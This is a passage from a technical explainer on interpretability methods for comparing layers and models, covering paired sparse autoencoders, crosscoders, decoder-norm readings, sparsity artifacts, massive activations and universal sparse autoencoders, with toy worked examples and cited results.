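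The cycle loss encodes layer 1, decodes into layer 2, encodes the result again and decodes back into layer 1. It never compares a reconstruction with the real partner of an activation vector, so it also works without paired data, but it can be zero even when the predictions for the other layer are wrong. For example, suppose the toy layers are A = (s1, s2, s3) and C = (s1, s2, s4), and the code from A is (s1, s2, s3). C's decoder writes the first latent into C's third neuron and the third latent into its first neuron. If C's encoder reverses this swap, the cycle loss and the self-reconstruction loss are both zero, but the prediction for C is (s3, s2, s1), with an R² of −0.33. Running the same images through both networks provides paired data without extra work, so in that case there is little reason to rely on the cycle loss.

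### The training loop

1. Run the same images through both networks, keep the networks' weights frozen, and store the activation vectors in pairs.
2. Centre each layer and divide it by a constant so that both layers have the same total variance. Otherwise, the layer with larger activations dominates the loss.
3. Take a batch of pairs and compute the codes z_1 and z_2.
4. Pass each code through both decoders to get four reconstructions.
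5. Compute the total loss, for example L = L_self + a·L_cross + b·L_agree, where a and b are weights that the researcher chooses.
6. Adjust both encoders and both decoders to lower L, and return to step 3 with a new batch.
7. After training, compute the four R² values on held-out images.

For their vision models, Dhimoila and colleagues used 1.2 million ImageNet images, batches of 1,024 and about 40 passes through the data. Their dictionaries had eight latents for every neuron in the layer and, on average, one active latent for every 20 neurons. A layer with 768 neurons would therefore have 6,144 latents, with about 38 active on average. With the activations already stored, training took about 40 minutes on one H100 graphics processor.

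### What the losses do in the linear case

Dhimoila and colleagues derived the exact best solution for a code with K latents when the encoders and decoders are linear and sparsity is not enforced.

Training with self-reconstruction alone amounts to running a separate principal component analysis (PCA) on each layer. Each encoder keeps the K directions in which its own layer varies most, regardless of how the other layer varies, because no other K directions allow a better linear reconstruction.

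Code agreement alone has a useless solution, in which both encoders output zero for every image. To exclude it, suppose that the codes must be whitened, meaning that the latents within each code are uncorrelated and each has a variance of one. The loss then expands to

L_agree = 2K − 2·(ρ_1 + ρ_2 + … + ρ_K)

where ρ_k is the correlation between latent k in one code and latent k in the other. Minimising the loss therefore means maximising the correlations between paired latents, as CCA does. Code agreement does not involve the decoders. Adding self-reconstruction determines them, and each becomes the best linear predictor of its layer from that layer's own code.

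Cross-reconstruction alone also determines only the combined map from encoder 1 through decoder 2, not the encoder and decoder separately, because it amounts to regression from one layer to the other through a bottleneck of K numbers. With self-reconstruction added and the codes whitened, the encoders are again the CCA directions. Each layer's decoder is then a weighted average of the decoder that best reconstructs the layer from its own code and the one that best reconstructs it from the other layer's code.

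| Losses | Encoders | Link between the layers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reconstruction | Each layer's principal components | None |
| Cycle | Each layer's principal components | An arbitrary invertible map |
| Self-reconstruction and code agreement, whitened codes | CCA directions | Correlation across images |
| Self-reconstruction and cross-reconstruction, whitened codes | CCA directions | Correlation across images |

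The weight on self-reconstruction can affect the encoders in the last two rows unless the layers themselves are whitened before training, although Dhimoila and colleagues conclude that it doesn't. Suppose s3 in A and s4 in C are ten times as strong as the other sources, and the code has only one latent. CCA would use it for s1 or s2, which the layers share. Using it for s3 in A and s4 in C instead raises the agreement loss from 0 to 2 but lowers the self-reconstruction loss from 202 to 4. If the weight on self-reconstruction is more than 1/99 of the weight on agreement, the total loss is lower when the latent encodes the two unrelated sources. A paired autoencoder with a narrow code can miss a weak shared feature because each layer has a stronger one of its own.

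Averaging the decoders causes another problem. In the original A and C with three latents, CCA assigns the third latent to s3 in A and to s4 in C. The decoder for C should give this latent a weight of 1 when rebuilding C from its own code, but 0 when rebuilding it from A's code, because s3 is unrelated to s4. If both losses count equally, the learned weight is 0.5. Self-reconstruction then has an R² of 0.92 instead of 1, and cross-reconstruction has 0.58 instead of the possible 0.67. A fourth latent would solve this, with the codes (s1, s2, s3, 0) for A and (s1, s2, 0, s4) for C, but whitening rules this out because it requires every latent to vary in both codes.

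### Collapsing codes

The useless solution to code agreement doesn't disappear when self-reconstruction is added. Take any pair of trained autoencoders, multiply both codes by a small number ε, and have each decoder multiply its input by 1/ε before decoding:

- New code: z′ = ε·z
- New decoder: D′(z′) = D(z′/ε) = D(z)
- New agreement loss: ‖ε·z_1 − ε·z_2‖² = ε²·‖z_1 − z_2‖²

Every self- and cross-reconstruction stays exactly the same. With ε = 0.01, the agreement loss falls by a factor of 10,000 even though the codes agree no better than before. The TopK rule doesn't prevent this, since the largest scores remain the largest after scaling.

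Gala, Gouwens and colleagues (2019), in *A coupled autoencoder approach for multi-modal analysis of cell types*, proved that this loss keeps pushing the codes towards zero. They also showed that batch normalisation, a common remedy, is not enough. It stops the codes from shrinking by rescaling each latent separately to a variance of one within each training batch, but the codes can still collapse onto a line, with every latent a near-copy of the one that agrees best between the two autoencoders.

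The toy layers A and C show how. With honest codes, the third latent is s3 in A and s4 in C, and the agreement loss is 2. Now replace the third latent with

√(1 − ε²)·s1 + ε·s3 in A, and √(1 − ε²)·s1 + ε·s4 in C

The second latent still has a variance of one, but the agreement loss is only 2ε², or 0.0002 for ε = 0.01. No information is lost, because the decoder can subtract the first latent's contribution and multiply the small remainder by 100. Gala and colleagues observed both failures when they trained two autoencoders on the same handwritten digits. The codes shrank to a point without normalisation and collapsed to a line with batch normalisation.

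Their first fix is to whiten the codes using the full covariance matrix of the latents:

ẑ = (BᵀB)^(−1/2)·z

Here each row of B is the centred code of one input, divided by √(n − 1) for a batch of n inputs. The agreement loss compares ẑ_1 with ẑ_2. Near-copies among the latents no longer help, because whitening removes what they have in common and magnifies what is left.

Estimating a full covariance matrix takes many inputs, so this fix becomes unreliable with small batches or long codes. Gala and colleagues therefore propose a second version, which keeps batch normalisation and divides the agreement loss by the variance of the code in its narrowest direction:

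L_agree = ‖z̄_1 − z̄_2‖² / min(σ²_min(B_1), σ²_min(B_2))

The bars stand for batch normalisation, B_1 and B_2 contain the normalised codes, and σ_min is the smallest singular value of the matrix. When codes collapse onto a line, they have almost no variance in their narrowest direction, so the loss goes up. In the toy example, the loss is still 2 for the uncollapsed codes but is now about 4 for the collapsed ones. On gene expression data, this version gave better reconstructions than full whitening when batches were small or codes were long.

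Neither fix carries over directly to a wide sparse autoencoder. With 6,144 latents and batches of 1,024, the covariance matrix has no inverse, and some directions of the code have no variance within a batch. A simpler safeguard is to constrain every decoder direction to unit length. The decoder then cannot make up for shrunken codes or amplify tiny differences between latents, so both forms of collapse would increase the reconstruction loss.

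Even when collapse is prevented, agreement and reconstruction trade off against each other. Gala and colleagues applied their method to 1,518 cells from the mouse visual cortex with both gene expression and electrical recordings. Codes of only three numbers were enough to predict a cell's genetic type from its electrical activity, with about 80% accuracy for 15 types and 70% for 25. Increasing the weight on agreement made the codes more consistent but the reconstructions worse, because each kind of measurement contains information that the other lacks.

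### Shared and private latents

The code agreement loss penalizes every feature that only one layer has, even when the latent encodes it correctly. Suppose a latent encodes s3 in A and stays at zero in C, and its decoder direction has length one. If the latent's value in A is t·s3, the self-reconstruction error is (1 − t)² and the agreement penalty is b·t². Their sum is lowest at t = 1/(1 + b), so with b = 1 the latent has only half its correct value.

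One solution is to split each code into a shared part c and a private part p. Code agreement and cross-reconstruction use only the shared part, while self-reconstruction uses both. *From Representational Complementarity to Dual Systems* (2026) does this for two image encoders in a driving system, one taken from a vision-language model and one trained on images only. Its decoders are linear:

x̂_1 = W_1·c_1 + U_1·p_1 + b_1

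W_1 contains layer 1's directions for the shared latents, U_1 contains its directions for the private latents, and b_1 is an offset. These terms allow several reconstructions of the same layer. When A is compared with C, an ideal split into the shared sources s1 and s2 and the private sources s3 and s4 would give the following results.

| Reconstruction of A | Shared code from | Private code from | R² |
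|---|---|---|---|
| Full | A | A | 1 |
| Shared only, self | A | – | 0.67 |
| Shared only, cross | C | – | 0.67 |
| Mixed | C | A | 1 |

If the cross value in the third row were well below the self value in the second, C's shared code would be a poor substitute for A's, and the latents would not really be shared. The mixed reconstruction tests the same substitution with the private part restored.

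The split needs some pressure to keep it honest. An autoencoder could put everything into the private latents and still reconstruct both layers perfectly, or it could keep a second copy of the shared features there. Yi, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Shared-AE*, address this with a measure of how far apart two distributions f and g are, the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence:

D(f, g) = −log( ∫fg / √(∫f² · ∫g²) )

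It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. The total loss is

L = reconstruction errors + α·D(c_1, c_2) + β·D⁻¹(c_1, p_1) + γ·D⁻¹(c_2, p_2) + δ·D⁻¹(p_1, p_2)

The α term pulls the two shared codes together. The other three terms use the inverse divergence, which is large when distributions are similar, so they push the private codes away from the shared codes and from each other.

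Yi and colleagues built the method to compare the brain activity of mice with their behaviour, and first tested it on artificial data whose shared and private features were known. One input was an image of a three-dimensional object and the other was a time series. Both contained the object's size and orientation. Only the image showed its shape, and only the time series contained a noise variable with four possible values. The shared latents separated sizes and orientations, while the image's private latents captured shape and the time series' private latents captured noise. The shared latents of the two inputs were also much more strongly correlated than the private ones.

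The divergence compares the distribution of codes over all inputs, not the two codes for each input, so shuffling the images in one layer wouldn't change it. If the independent sources s3 and s4 have the same distribution, a shared latent that encodes s3 in A and s4 in C has zero divergence. The successful test shows that training can avoid this mistake, but the loss doesn't rule it out. Because paired images are available for any two layers, an agreement loss on the paired shared codes is safer.

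### Reading the four R² values

The four reconstructions of a trained pair give a 2×2 table of R² values:

| | Decoded into layer 1 | Decoded into layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Code from layer 1 | Self | Cross |
| Code from layer 2 | Cross | Self |

The useful comparison is between entries in the same column, because they describe the same target layer. The self value shows how much of the layer the autoencoder can rebuild at all. With a cross value of 0.60, little is missing if the self value is 0.62, but a lot is missing if it is 0.95. If both values are low, the autoencoder is too weak for the comparison to mean much.

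With enough latents and ideal training, the toy layers give these values. The last row adds a smaller layer that contains only s1 and s2.

| First and second layer | Both self values | First into second | Second into first | Shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 of 3 |
| A and C | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2 of 3 |
| A* and C* | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1 of 3 |
| A and (s1, s2) | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | All of the second layer's |

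The values for A and C match the share of common features only because all the sources have the same variance. For A* = (10·s1, s2, s3) and C* = (10·s1, s4, s5), R² has the same bias towards strong features as in ordinary regression. Handling the largest principal component separately can expose this bias, because the autoencoder then has to account for the rest. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for pairs of layers in the language model Pythia-1.4B. In A* and C*, removing s1 would leave the self values at 1 and reduce the cross values to 0.

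The last row has the same asymmetry as regression, and averaging the two cross values would hide it.

Narrow codes can distort the table too. *Task-guided cross-subject latent alignment* (2026) connected brain scans and the layers of a ResNet-50 through a code of 32 numbers. When each layer was rebuilt from its own code, the correlation between real and rebuilt activations was 0.51 for the first convolution and 0.59 for the final pooled layer, but markedly lower in between. Intermediate layers vary in more independent directions, so 32 numbers capture less of them. This also limited how well those layers could be reconstructed from brain scans, however much they had in common with the brain activity. Comparisons of cross values across depths therefore need to account for differences in the self values.

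### Why a dense code doesn't identify features

A table full of ones still doesn't show that the latents are features. A and B contain the same three sources, but B's neurons mix s1 and s2. An ideal linear autoencoder could use the sources themselves as its latents:

(s1, s2, s3)

It could equally well use B's mixtures:

((s1 − s2)/√2, (s1 + s2)/√2, s3)

Both give perfect self- and cross-reconstruction for both layers, and perfect code agreement. In general, any rotation R can be applied to both codes and undone in both decoders without changing any of the losses:

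z_1 → z_1·R, z_2 → z_2·R, D(z) → D(z·R⁻¹)

CCA reduces this freedom only when the correlations differ. For A* and C* the correlations are 1, 0 and 0, so CCA gives s1 its own latent. For A and C they are 1, 1 and 0, which separates the two shared sources from the private one but allows any mixture of s1 and s2. A dense code can therefore recover the space that two layers share without recovering the individual features in it.

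Sparsity can make one of the two codes better than the other. Suppose each source is active on one image in ten, independently of the others. The code made of the sources then has 0.3 active latents per image on average. In the rotated code, the first two latents are both active whenever s1 or s2 is, which is 19% of the time, so the average is 0.48. A penalty on active latents therefore makes the first code the better solution. The TopK rule has a similar effect if k is small. With k = 1, the first code perfectly rebuilds every image that contains a single source, while the rotated code rebuilds only half of the squared length when that source is s1 or s2. With k = 3, all the latents can be active at once, so the rule doesn't distinguish the two codes.

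This argument assumes that the layers combine features linearly, that few features are active at once, and that the features vary independently enough to be told apart. Dhimoila and colleagues make the last two assumptions explicit in their model of the data, which treats features as independent and sparse. If s1 and s2 always occurred together at the same strength, a single latent for their sum would be sparser than one latent for each. If a layer has more features than neurons, the features' directions must also differ enough for the encoder to separate them. Training must also find the sparsest code, but differences between random seeds suggest that it often doesn't. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) points out that two features from different runs can have the same direction but be active on different parts of an image.

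Even when all of this works, the shared code may not reflect how each layer divides its information. In the earlier example with colours and shapes, one layer has directions for "red" and "square", and the other has a direction for each of the four combinations. If r and q are 1 for red and square and 0 otherwise, an encoder with a single ReLU step can compute all four combinations from the first layer:

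- red square: max(0, r + q − 1)
- red circle: max(0, r − q)
- blue square: max(0, q − r)
- blue circle: max(0, 1 − r − q)

A paired autoencoder with k = 1 can use the four combinations as its shared latents, because a linear decoder can recover "red" by adding the two latents for red combinations and "square" by adding the two for square combinations. For each image, both encoders activate the same latent, and all four R² values are 1. However, only the second layer has a separate direction for each combination. The first layer's encoder has to compute the combinations from "red" and "square".

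## Crosscoders, which compute one sparse code from several layers

A crosscoder reads all the layers together, computes a single code, and rebuilds every layer from it. It therefore doesn't need the extra loss that a paired autoencoder uses to make the separate codes from each layer agree. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a research note they call preliminary.

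Let x_1, x_2, … be the activation vectors that one input produces in the different layers. The crosscoder has an encoder E_l and a decoder D_l for each layer l:

- Code: z = ReLU(Σ_l E_l·x_l + b)
- Reconstruction of layer l: x̂_l = D_l·z + c_l
- Loss: L = Σ_l ‖x_l − x̂_l‖² + λ·Σ_i z_i·(Σ_l ‖d_(i,l)‖)

ReLU sets negative scores to zero, b and c_l are learned offsets, and d_(i,l) is the decoder direction of latent i in layer l. The last term is a sparsity penalty that multiplies each latent's value by the total length of its decoder directions, so shrinking the code and lengthening the directions to compensate doesn't lower the penalty. Some newer versions drop this term. For example, *fmxcoders* (2026) describes a crosscoder that enforces sparsity inside the encoder and trains on the reconstruction error alone.

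A crosscoder computes only one code, so there are no separate codes to train to agree or to check by cross-reconstruction. In the toy layers A = (s1, s2, s3) and C = (s1, s2, s4), each layer's encoder could supply half the value of s1. The sum would be correct, but either encoder alone would give half the right value, so reconstructions can fail when a researcher uses only one encoder.

### Reading decoder norms

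Each latent has one value per input but a separate direction in every layer. The length of that direction, its decoder norm, shows how much the latent contributes to rebuilding the layer. Only the ratio between layers is informative, because doubling a latent's value and halving all its directions changes nothing. For two layers, Lindsey and colleagues' relative norm is

Δ_i = ½·(1 + (‖d_(i,2)‖ − ‖d_(i,1)‖) / max(‖d_(i,1)‖, ‖d_(i,2)‖))

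The relative decoder norm is 0 for a latent that contributes only to the first layer, 1 for a latent that contributes only to the second, and 0.5 for a latent with equal decoder norms in both. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, count a latent as shared if this value is between 0.4 and 0.6, and as exclusive if it is below 0.1 or above 0.9.

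The table applies these cut-offs to the toy layers, including A* = (10·s1, s2, s3). Its results hold if the crosscoder has found the sources, the penalty is negligible, and the researcher has scaled both layers to the same total variance, as is usual.

| Layers | Latent for | Norm in first layer | Norm in second layer | Δ | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | s1 or s2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | Shared |
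| A and C | s3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Only in A |
| A and C | s4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Only in C |
| A and A* | s1 | 1 | 1.71 | 0.71 | Neither |
| A and A* | s2 or s3 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.09 | Only in A |

The reading is correct for A and C. It would also be correct for A and its rotated copy B, since a latent can have a different direction in each layer. But it is wrong for A and A*, which contain the same three features. Scaling A* down to match the variance of A makes s2 and s3 so weak that they appear to be missing. The relative norm measures a feature's strength compared with everything else in its layer, so a low value doesn't prove that the feature is absent.

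A high decoder norm for a layer shows that the latent helps rebuild that layer's activations, but not that the crosscoder can compute the latent from that layer's activations.

The penalty adds up the norms of a latent's directions in the separate layers. Lindsey and colleagues also considered joining these directions into one long vector and penalizing its length. For a latent with a norm of 1 in both layers, that length is √2, while the sum is 2. The long-vector version gives better reconstructions for a given number of active latents across the whole model. Lindsey and colleagues chose the sum for their experiments because it is better suited to finding layer-specific features and allows a fair comparison with ordinary autoencoders.

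### Features across 18 layers

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all layers of an 18-layer language model and compared it with 18 separate sparse autoencoders. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder reached a much lower loss. They take this as evidence that much of the structure is redundant across layers, so separate autoencoders have to relearn it at each one. The crosscoder also needed far fewer active latents to describe the whole model with the same error. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that removing duplicate features makes it easier to trace how one feature leads to another.

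A crosscoder needs fewer latents, but each one has weights for all 18 layers, so training a crosscoder takes as much compute as training 18 autoencoders that each have as many latents as the crosscoder. At large compute budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as separate autoencoders to reach the same loss. Restricting each latent to a window of neighbouring layers didn't help, because the loss rose steadily as the window narrowed.

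Most latents had their largest norm in one layer and smaller norms in the layers before and after it. Some faded suddenly, but many had substantial norms across most of the model. Their directions were much more stable from layer to layer than expected by chance, but still drifted considerably, even across layers where the norm stayed high. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that residual connections do not simply carry these features forward unchanged.

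Drift may also occur because a decoder learns whatever helps it rebuild its layer, including the feature's effects in later layers. If "fur" in an early layer usually leads to "dog" in a later one, and the dictionary has no separate latent for "dog", the later decoder direction for "fur" will include part of "dog". The decoder direction then changes between layers even if the network represents "fur" along the same direction in both.

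A second experiment compared activations immediately before and after an MLP, the part of a transformer block that processes each token separately. The encoder took only the activations before the MLP as input, while the decoders reconstructed both those activations and the MLP's output. The relative norms formed three clear groups: latents present only before, latents present only after, and latents present in both. One latent present only in the output responded to words for uniqueness, and its inputs were latents for individual words such as "special" and "exceptional". For latents present in both, the directions before and after the MLP were only weakly similar on average, so the MLP's output seems to represent many of the input features in new directions.

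This version computes the code from the earlier activations alone, so it has a direction. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) applies a related idea to vision transformers. Its transcoder computes a separate sparse code for each layer and rebuilds each MLP's output from the codes of that layer and all earlier ones.

### One dictionary applied to every layer

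In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) instead used a multi-layer SAE, an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on each layer's activation vector as a separate example. A token in a 12-layer model therefore gives 12 examples and 12 codes, all with the same dictionary.

They first tried joining the layers' vectors into one input, much as a crosscoder does, but abandoned this because a single code for all layers can't show where a latent switches on or off. They also doubted that one code suited layers with very different information, since early layers mostly represent the current token and later ones represent more of its context.

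In language models from the Pythia family, most latents were active at many layers over many tokens, but at only one layer for any particular token. The researchers had expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on, because residual connections preserve information. They measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over the layers, using the variance of the layer number. Over many tokens, the spread of a typical latent was 54–88% of the spread for all latents combined. For a single token, the spread was only about 1–10% of that latent's usual spread.

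The toy layers suggest one way this could happen. In A and C, s3 and s4 have the same direction, (0, 0, 1), so a multi-layer SAE would represent both with one latent. That latent would be active in both layers overall but usually fire in only one for a given input. Like matching by cosine similarity, a multi-layer SAE can also miss a shared feature whose direction changes, such as s1 in A and its rotated copy, B.

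Lawson and colleagues partly corrected for changes of direction by translating each layer into the final layer's basis with a previously trained linear map. Latents then stayed active over somewhat more layers for a single token, but the overall pattern was similar.

These results don't directly contradict those of Lindsey and colleagues, because the two methods define a shared feature differently. A multi-layer SAE requires the same direction in each layer, while a crosscoder allows the direction to differ between layers if it fits the same pattern of activity. A crosscoder latent also has only one value per token, so it can't be active at layer 3 and inactive at layer 9. Some of the persistence found with crosscoders therefore comes from the method itself.

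### How the penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive

Lindsey and colleagues also used a crosscoder to compare one layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet with the same layer of the base model that Anthropic fine-tuned to make it. Of a million latents, between 4,000 and 5,000 were exclusive to each version. The exclusive and shared latents again formed clearly separate groups, but most of the exclusive ones had no obvious interpretation.

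Minder and colleagues found two ways the sparsity penalty can produce such groups even when the underlying features are shared. Both can also affect comparisons between layers.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a feature from the layer where it is weaker. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 in the first layer and 0.3 in the second, its latent has a value of 1 when active, and λ is 0.6. If the decoder norm in the second layer is m, the error plus the penalty for that layer is

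(0.3 − m)² + 0.6·m = 0.09 + m²

This is lowest at m = 0, so training removes the feature from the second decoder. The best norm in the first layer is 0.7. The relative norm is therefore 0, which means "only in the first layer", although the second layer contains the feature at almost a third of its strength in the first. Since many features strengthen and fade gradually with depth, this could make them seem to begin and end more abruptly than they do.

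In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a shared feature with different latents in the two layers. A shared latent with a norm of 1 in both layers and a value of 1 has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. Two exclusive latents that fire on the same inputs, one for each layer, also have a total penalty of 2. The reconstructions are the same too, so the loss is the same in both cases. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, in which a latent exclusive to one model had exactly the same direction as a latent exclusive to the other.

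### Latent scaling and BatchTopK

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues take a latent that seems exclusive to one model and test whether it helps to explain the other model's activations. For a latent with value f and direction d in the first model, they find the multiplier β that minimises

Σ_x ‖β·f(x)·d − h(x)‖²

where h(x) is the activation vector of the second model for input x. They compute the same multiplier for the first model and divide the second model's multiplier by it. A ratio near 0 means that the latent is truly exclusive, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both.

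They then repeat the calculation twice, replacing h(x) first with the crosscoder's reconstruction and then with its reconstruction error. If the latent explains the error, the crosscoder has left out the feature, which indicates shrinkage. If the latent explains the reconstruction, other latents already represent the feature, which indicates decoupling.

Minder and colleagues tested this on the middle layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B, comparing the base and chat versions. Their crosscoder with the original penalty had 3,176 latents that appeared exclusive to the chat model. Most of these latents failed the test, which required a ratio below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

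They fix this by replacing the penalty with BatchTopK. For a batch of n inputs, BatchTopK keeps the n·k latent activations that are largest after weighting by decoder norm and sets the rest to zero, so some inputs can have more active latents than others. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a weak decoder direction to zero. A shared latent also uses only one of the n·k activations on an input where two exclusive latents would use two. Most of the latents that seemed exclusive under BatchTopK passed the test, and the relative norm agreed closely with the ratios.

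An intervention supported this result. The researchers added the chat model's supposedly exclusive latents to the base model's activations, ran the sum through the rest of the chat model, and measured how much closer the output came to the real chat model's. They measured this on the first few tokens of each answer, where the two models differ most. With BatchTopK, the half of the latents with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap, while the other half closed only 6%. With the original penalty, the relative norm didn't identify the more useful half, but latent scaling did.

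Adding all of the latents closed 78% of the gap for both crosscoders. The two captured about the same amount of the behavioural difference but divided it among latents differently. Their reconstruction errors also contained much of the difference, especially over full answers. A list of exclusive latents is therefore incomplete even when every entry is correct.

Minder and colleagues saw similar effects in chat models from the Llama 3 family and in models fine-tuned for reasoning and medical knowledge. All of these tests compare versions of a model, not different layers. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* gives results for layers 12 and 16 of Pythia-1.4B. It counts a latent as exclusive if its norm in one layer is more than nine times its norm in the other. Minder and colleagues' cut-off corresponds to five times. With the sum-of-norms penalty, the count depended heavily on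 λ:

| λ | Average active latents | Only in layer 12 | Only in layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,708 | 7.3% | 20.8% |
| 0.003 | 620 | 0.06% | 7.1% |
| 0.01 | 63 | 0.02% | 1.1% |

With the long-vector penalty or a TopK rule, no latent was exclusive to either layer. The share of exclusive latents in the same two layers therefore ranged from zero to 28%, depending on the training objective. Shrinkage alone would not produce the trend, since a stronger penalty should delete more weak directions, not fewer. At the lowest λ, a third of the 8,192 latents are active at once, so the codes are hardly sparse and their exclusive latents are poor candidates for features.

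### Massive activations

Massive activations, which are extreme values in a few neurons at a few tokens, can also distort a crosscoder. Many transformers produce them, and they can put most of a layer's variance along its first principal component (PC1). *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that PC1 held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models.

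A TopK autoencoder has many equally good ways to rebuild this component. Let p be the direction of PC1 and q a direction perpendicular to it, and suppose the activation vector is 10·p. A single latent along p can rebuild it with a value of 10. Two latents with directions (p + q)/√2 and (p − q)/√2 can also rebuild it, each with a value of 7.07, because their q parts cancel. Both solutions have zero error, so different training runs learn different sets of latents.

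These latents also appear very important, because removing one of the two leaves an error of 5 along p and 5 along q, even though the activation vector had no component along q. A ranking by importance therefore puts the least reproducible latents at the top. Adding a penalty on the size of the code favours the single latent, whose value of 10 is smaller than the pair's total of 14.1. In GPT-2, 95% of the 50 most important latents recurred with another random seed when such a penalty was added, up from 6% without it.

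The researchers trained crosscoders on four pairs of activations from Pythia-1.4B, using three random seeds for each pair. They ranked the latents by how much removing each one raised the reconstruction error. They then repeated the tests with a bypass, which subtracts PC1 from each layer before training and adds it back to the reconstruction afterwards. The table gives the share of the top 50 latents that recurred with another seed, and the R² for the variance outside PC1.

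| Pair | Top 50 recurring, standard | Top 50 recurring, bypass | R² outside PC1, standard | R² outside PC1, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 12 and an identical copy | 2.7% | 91.3% | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Layer 12 and a copy with PC1 doubled | 3.7% | 83.0% | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Layers 12 and 16 | 2.7% | 93.0% | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Layer 12 partway through and at the end of training | 2.7% | 93.0% | 0.64 | 0.72 |

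The identical copies are the easiest possible comparison because they share every feature, but almost none of the standard crosscoder's most important latents reappeared with a different seed. Scaling the layers separately or bypassing a random direction didn't help, so the improvement comes specifically from removing PC1.

These percentages measure agreement between training runs, so the 93% for layers 12 and 16 doesn't mean that the layers share 93% of their features. The bypass mainly changes which latents a researcher sees first. Across the whole dictionary, about 72% of latents recurred with or without it.

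PC1 can also distort comparisons of decoder norms. Suppose a layer is compared with a copy of itself in which the component along PC1 is doubled. A latent whose decoder vector is at 45 degrees to PC1 and has norm 1 in the original has norm 1.58 in the copy. Its relative norm is 0.68, outside the range that Minder and colleagues count as shared, although the two layers contain the same features.

Removing PC1 can discard a real shared feature, like s1 in A* and C*, so a researcher who removes it should compare that component separately.

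The same imbalance occurs in vision models. At block 8 of DINOv2, PC1 held 96% of the variance of the patch tokens. A sparse autoencoder explained 99% of the total variance there but only 66% of the variance outside PC1. The bypass was much less useful than in the language models. It raised the variance explained outside PC1 by only one percentage point, and the share of all latents that recurred across seeds fell from 29% to 17%. A version of DINOv2 with registers, which are extra tokens that the model can use for storage, had only 4% of its variance in PC1. These tests used ordinary autoencoders and a few hundred small images, so it isn't known whether the bypass would improve a crosscoder for vision models.

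### Following a vision transformer's features through training

In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) used crosscoders to study catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an earlier skill when a network learns a new one. They trained a small six-block vision transformer on five tasks in a row. Each task was to distinguish two CIFAR-10 classes, starting with dogs and trucks. For each of three layers, they trained a crosscoder on that layer in five versions of the network, one saved after each task. Each crosscoder had 192 latents, with six active at a time, and a separate decoder for each version.

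They distinguished two ways in which a feature can become harder to read. It can fade, meaning its decoder norm shrinks, or it can overlap more with other features. For overlap, they used a measure called allocated capacity:

C_i = (d_i·d_i)² / Σ_j (d_i·d_j)²

Here d_i is the feature's decoder direction in one version of the network, and the sum includes every latent j. The capacity is 1 if the direction is perpendicular to all the others and falls as it overlaps with them. The capacity was also computed after scaling all the directions to the same length, to separate overlap from fading.

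Near the output, accuracy on old tasks fell as the network learned new ones, and the five most important latents for each old task lost much of their norm. Their scaled capacity hardly changed, so the main problem appeared to be fading rather than overlap. Overlap increased more in a variant with one classifier for all classes.

Masip and colleagues then checked whether the features were still intact but no longer lined up with the classifier. They built a new classifier for each old task from the current decoder directions of that task's important latents. The new classifiers restored accuracy for the first task but improved it only slightly for the others, which also suggests that the features had faded.

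Features in the two earlier layers instead gained norm and capacity as training continued, whereas previous studies had found that early layers stay mostly stable. In one example, a latent for flat surfaces such as floors faded in the last layer after the first task, and a similar latent became important in a middle layer by the fifth task. Each layer had its own crosscoder, so the researchers matched these two latents by looking at where they were active in images.

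Masip and colleagues call the results preliminary and did not test how much the results vary between crosscoders. Their training loss also included a small sum-of-norms penalty, which could exaggerate fading through the shrinkage that Minder and colleagues describe. Because all five versions share one code, the method can't directly show whether a latent would respond to fewer images after later training. Such a change could appear only as a smaller norm or a larger reconstruction error.

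## Shared latent spaces across different vision models

Paired autoencoders can link more than two models, but M models have M codes and M decoders, and therefore M² reconstructions to compute. Thasarathan and colleagues reduce this work with the universal sparse autoencoder (USAE), which gives each model its own encoder and decoder but updates only one model's pair at a time.

### Training a universal sparse autoencoder

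1. Run the same images through all the models and standardise each model's activations.
2. Pick one model i at random and encode its activations with the TopK rule.
3. Decode this one code with every model's decoder.
4. Add up the reconstruction errors for all the models.
5. Update encoder i and decoder i, leave the others unchanged, and return to step 2.

If E_i is the chosen encoder and D_j is the decoder of model j, the loss for one step is

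L = Σ_j ‖x_j − D_j(E_i(x_i))‖

With three models, each step takes one encoding and three decodings, instead of three encodings and nine decodings. Picking one source and one target at random would take even less work per step, but Thasarathan and colleagues say it converges slowly.

Over many steps, this loss covers every self-reconstruction and every cross-reconstruction. It has no term that rewards agreement between codes, so two encoders can still use different latents for the same feature. Under the update rule as written, decoder i changes only when model i is the source, and the only part of the loss that then depends on decoder i is the self-reconstruction of model i. Each decoder therefore learns only from its own model's codes, and the encoders have to learn codes that the other decoders can use.

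Thasarathan and colleagues trained a USAE with 6,144 latents on the final layers of DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised ViT, using ImageNet. They compared only patch tokens, removing the CLS token from DINOv2 and the ViT because SigLIP has none. They also resampled DINOv2's grid so that its patches covered the same parts of the image as the other models' patches.

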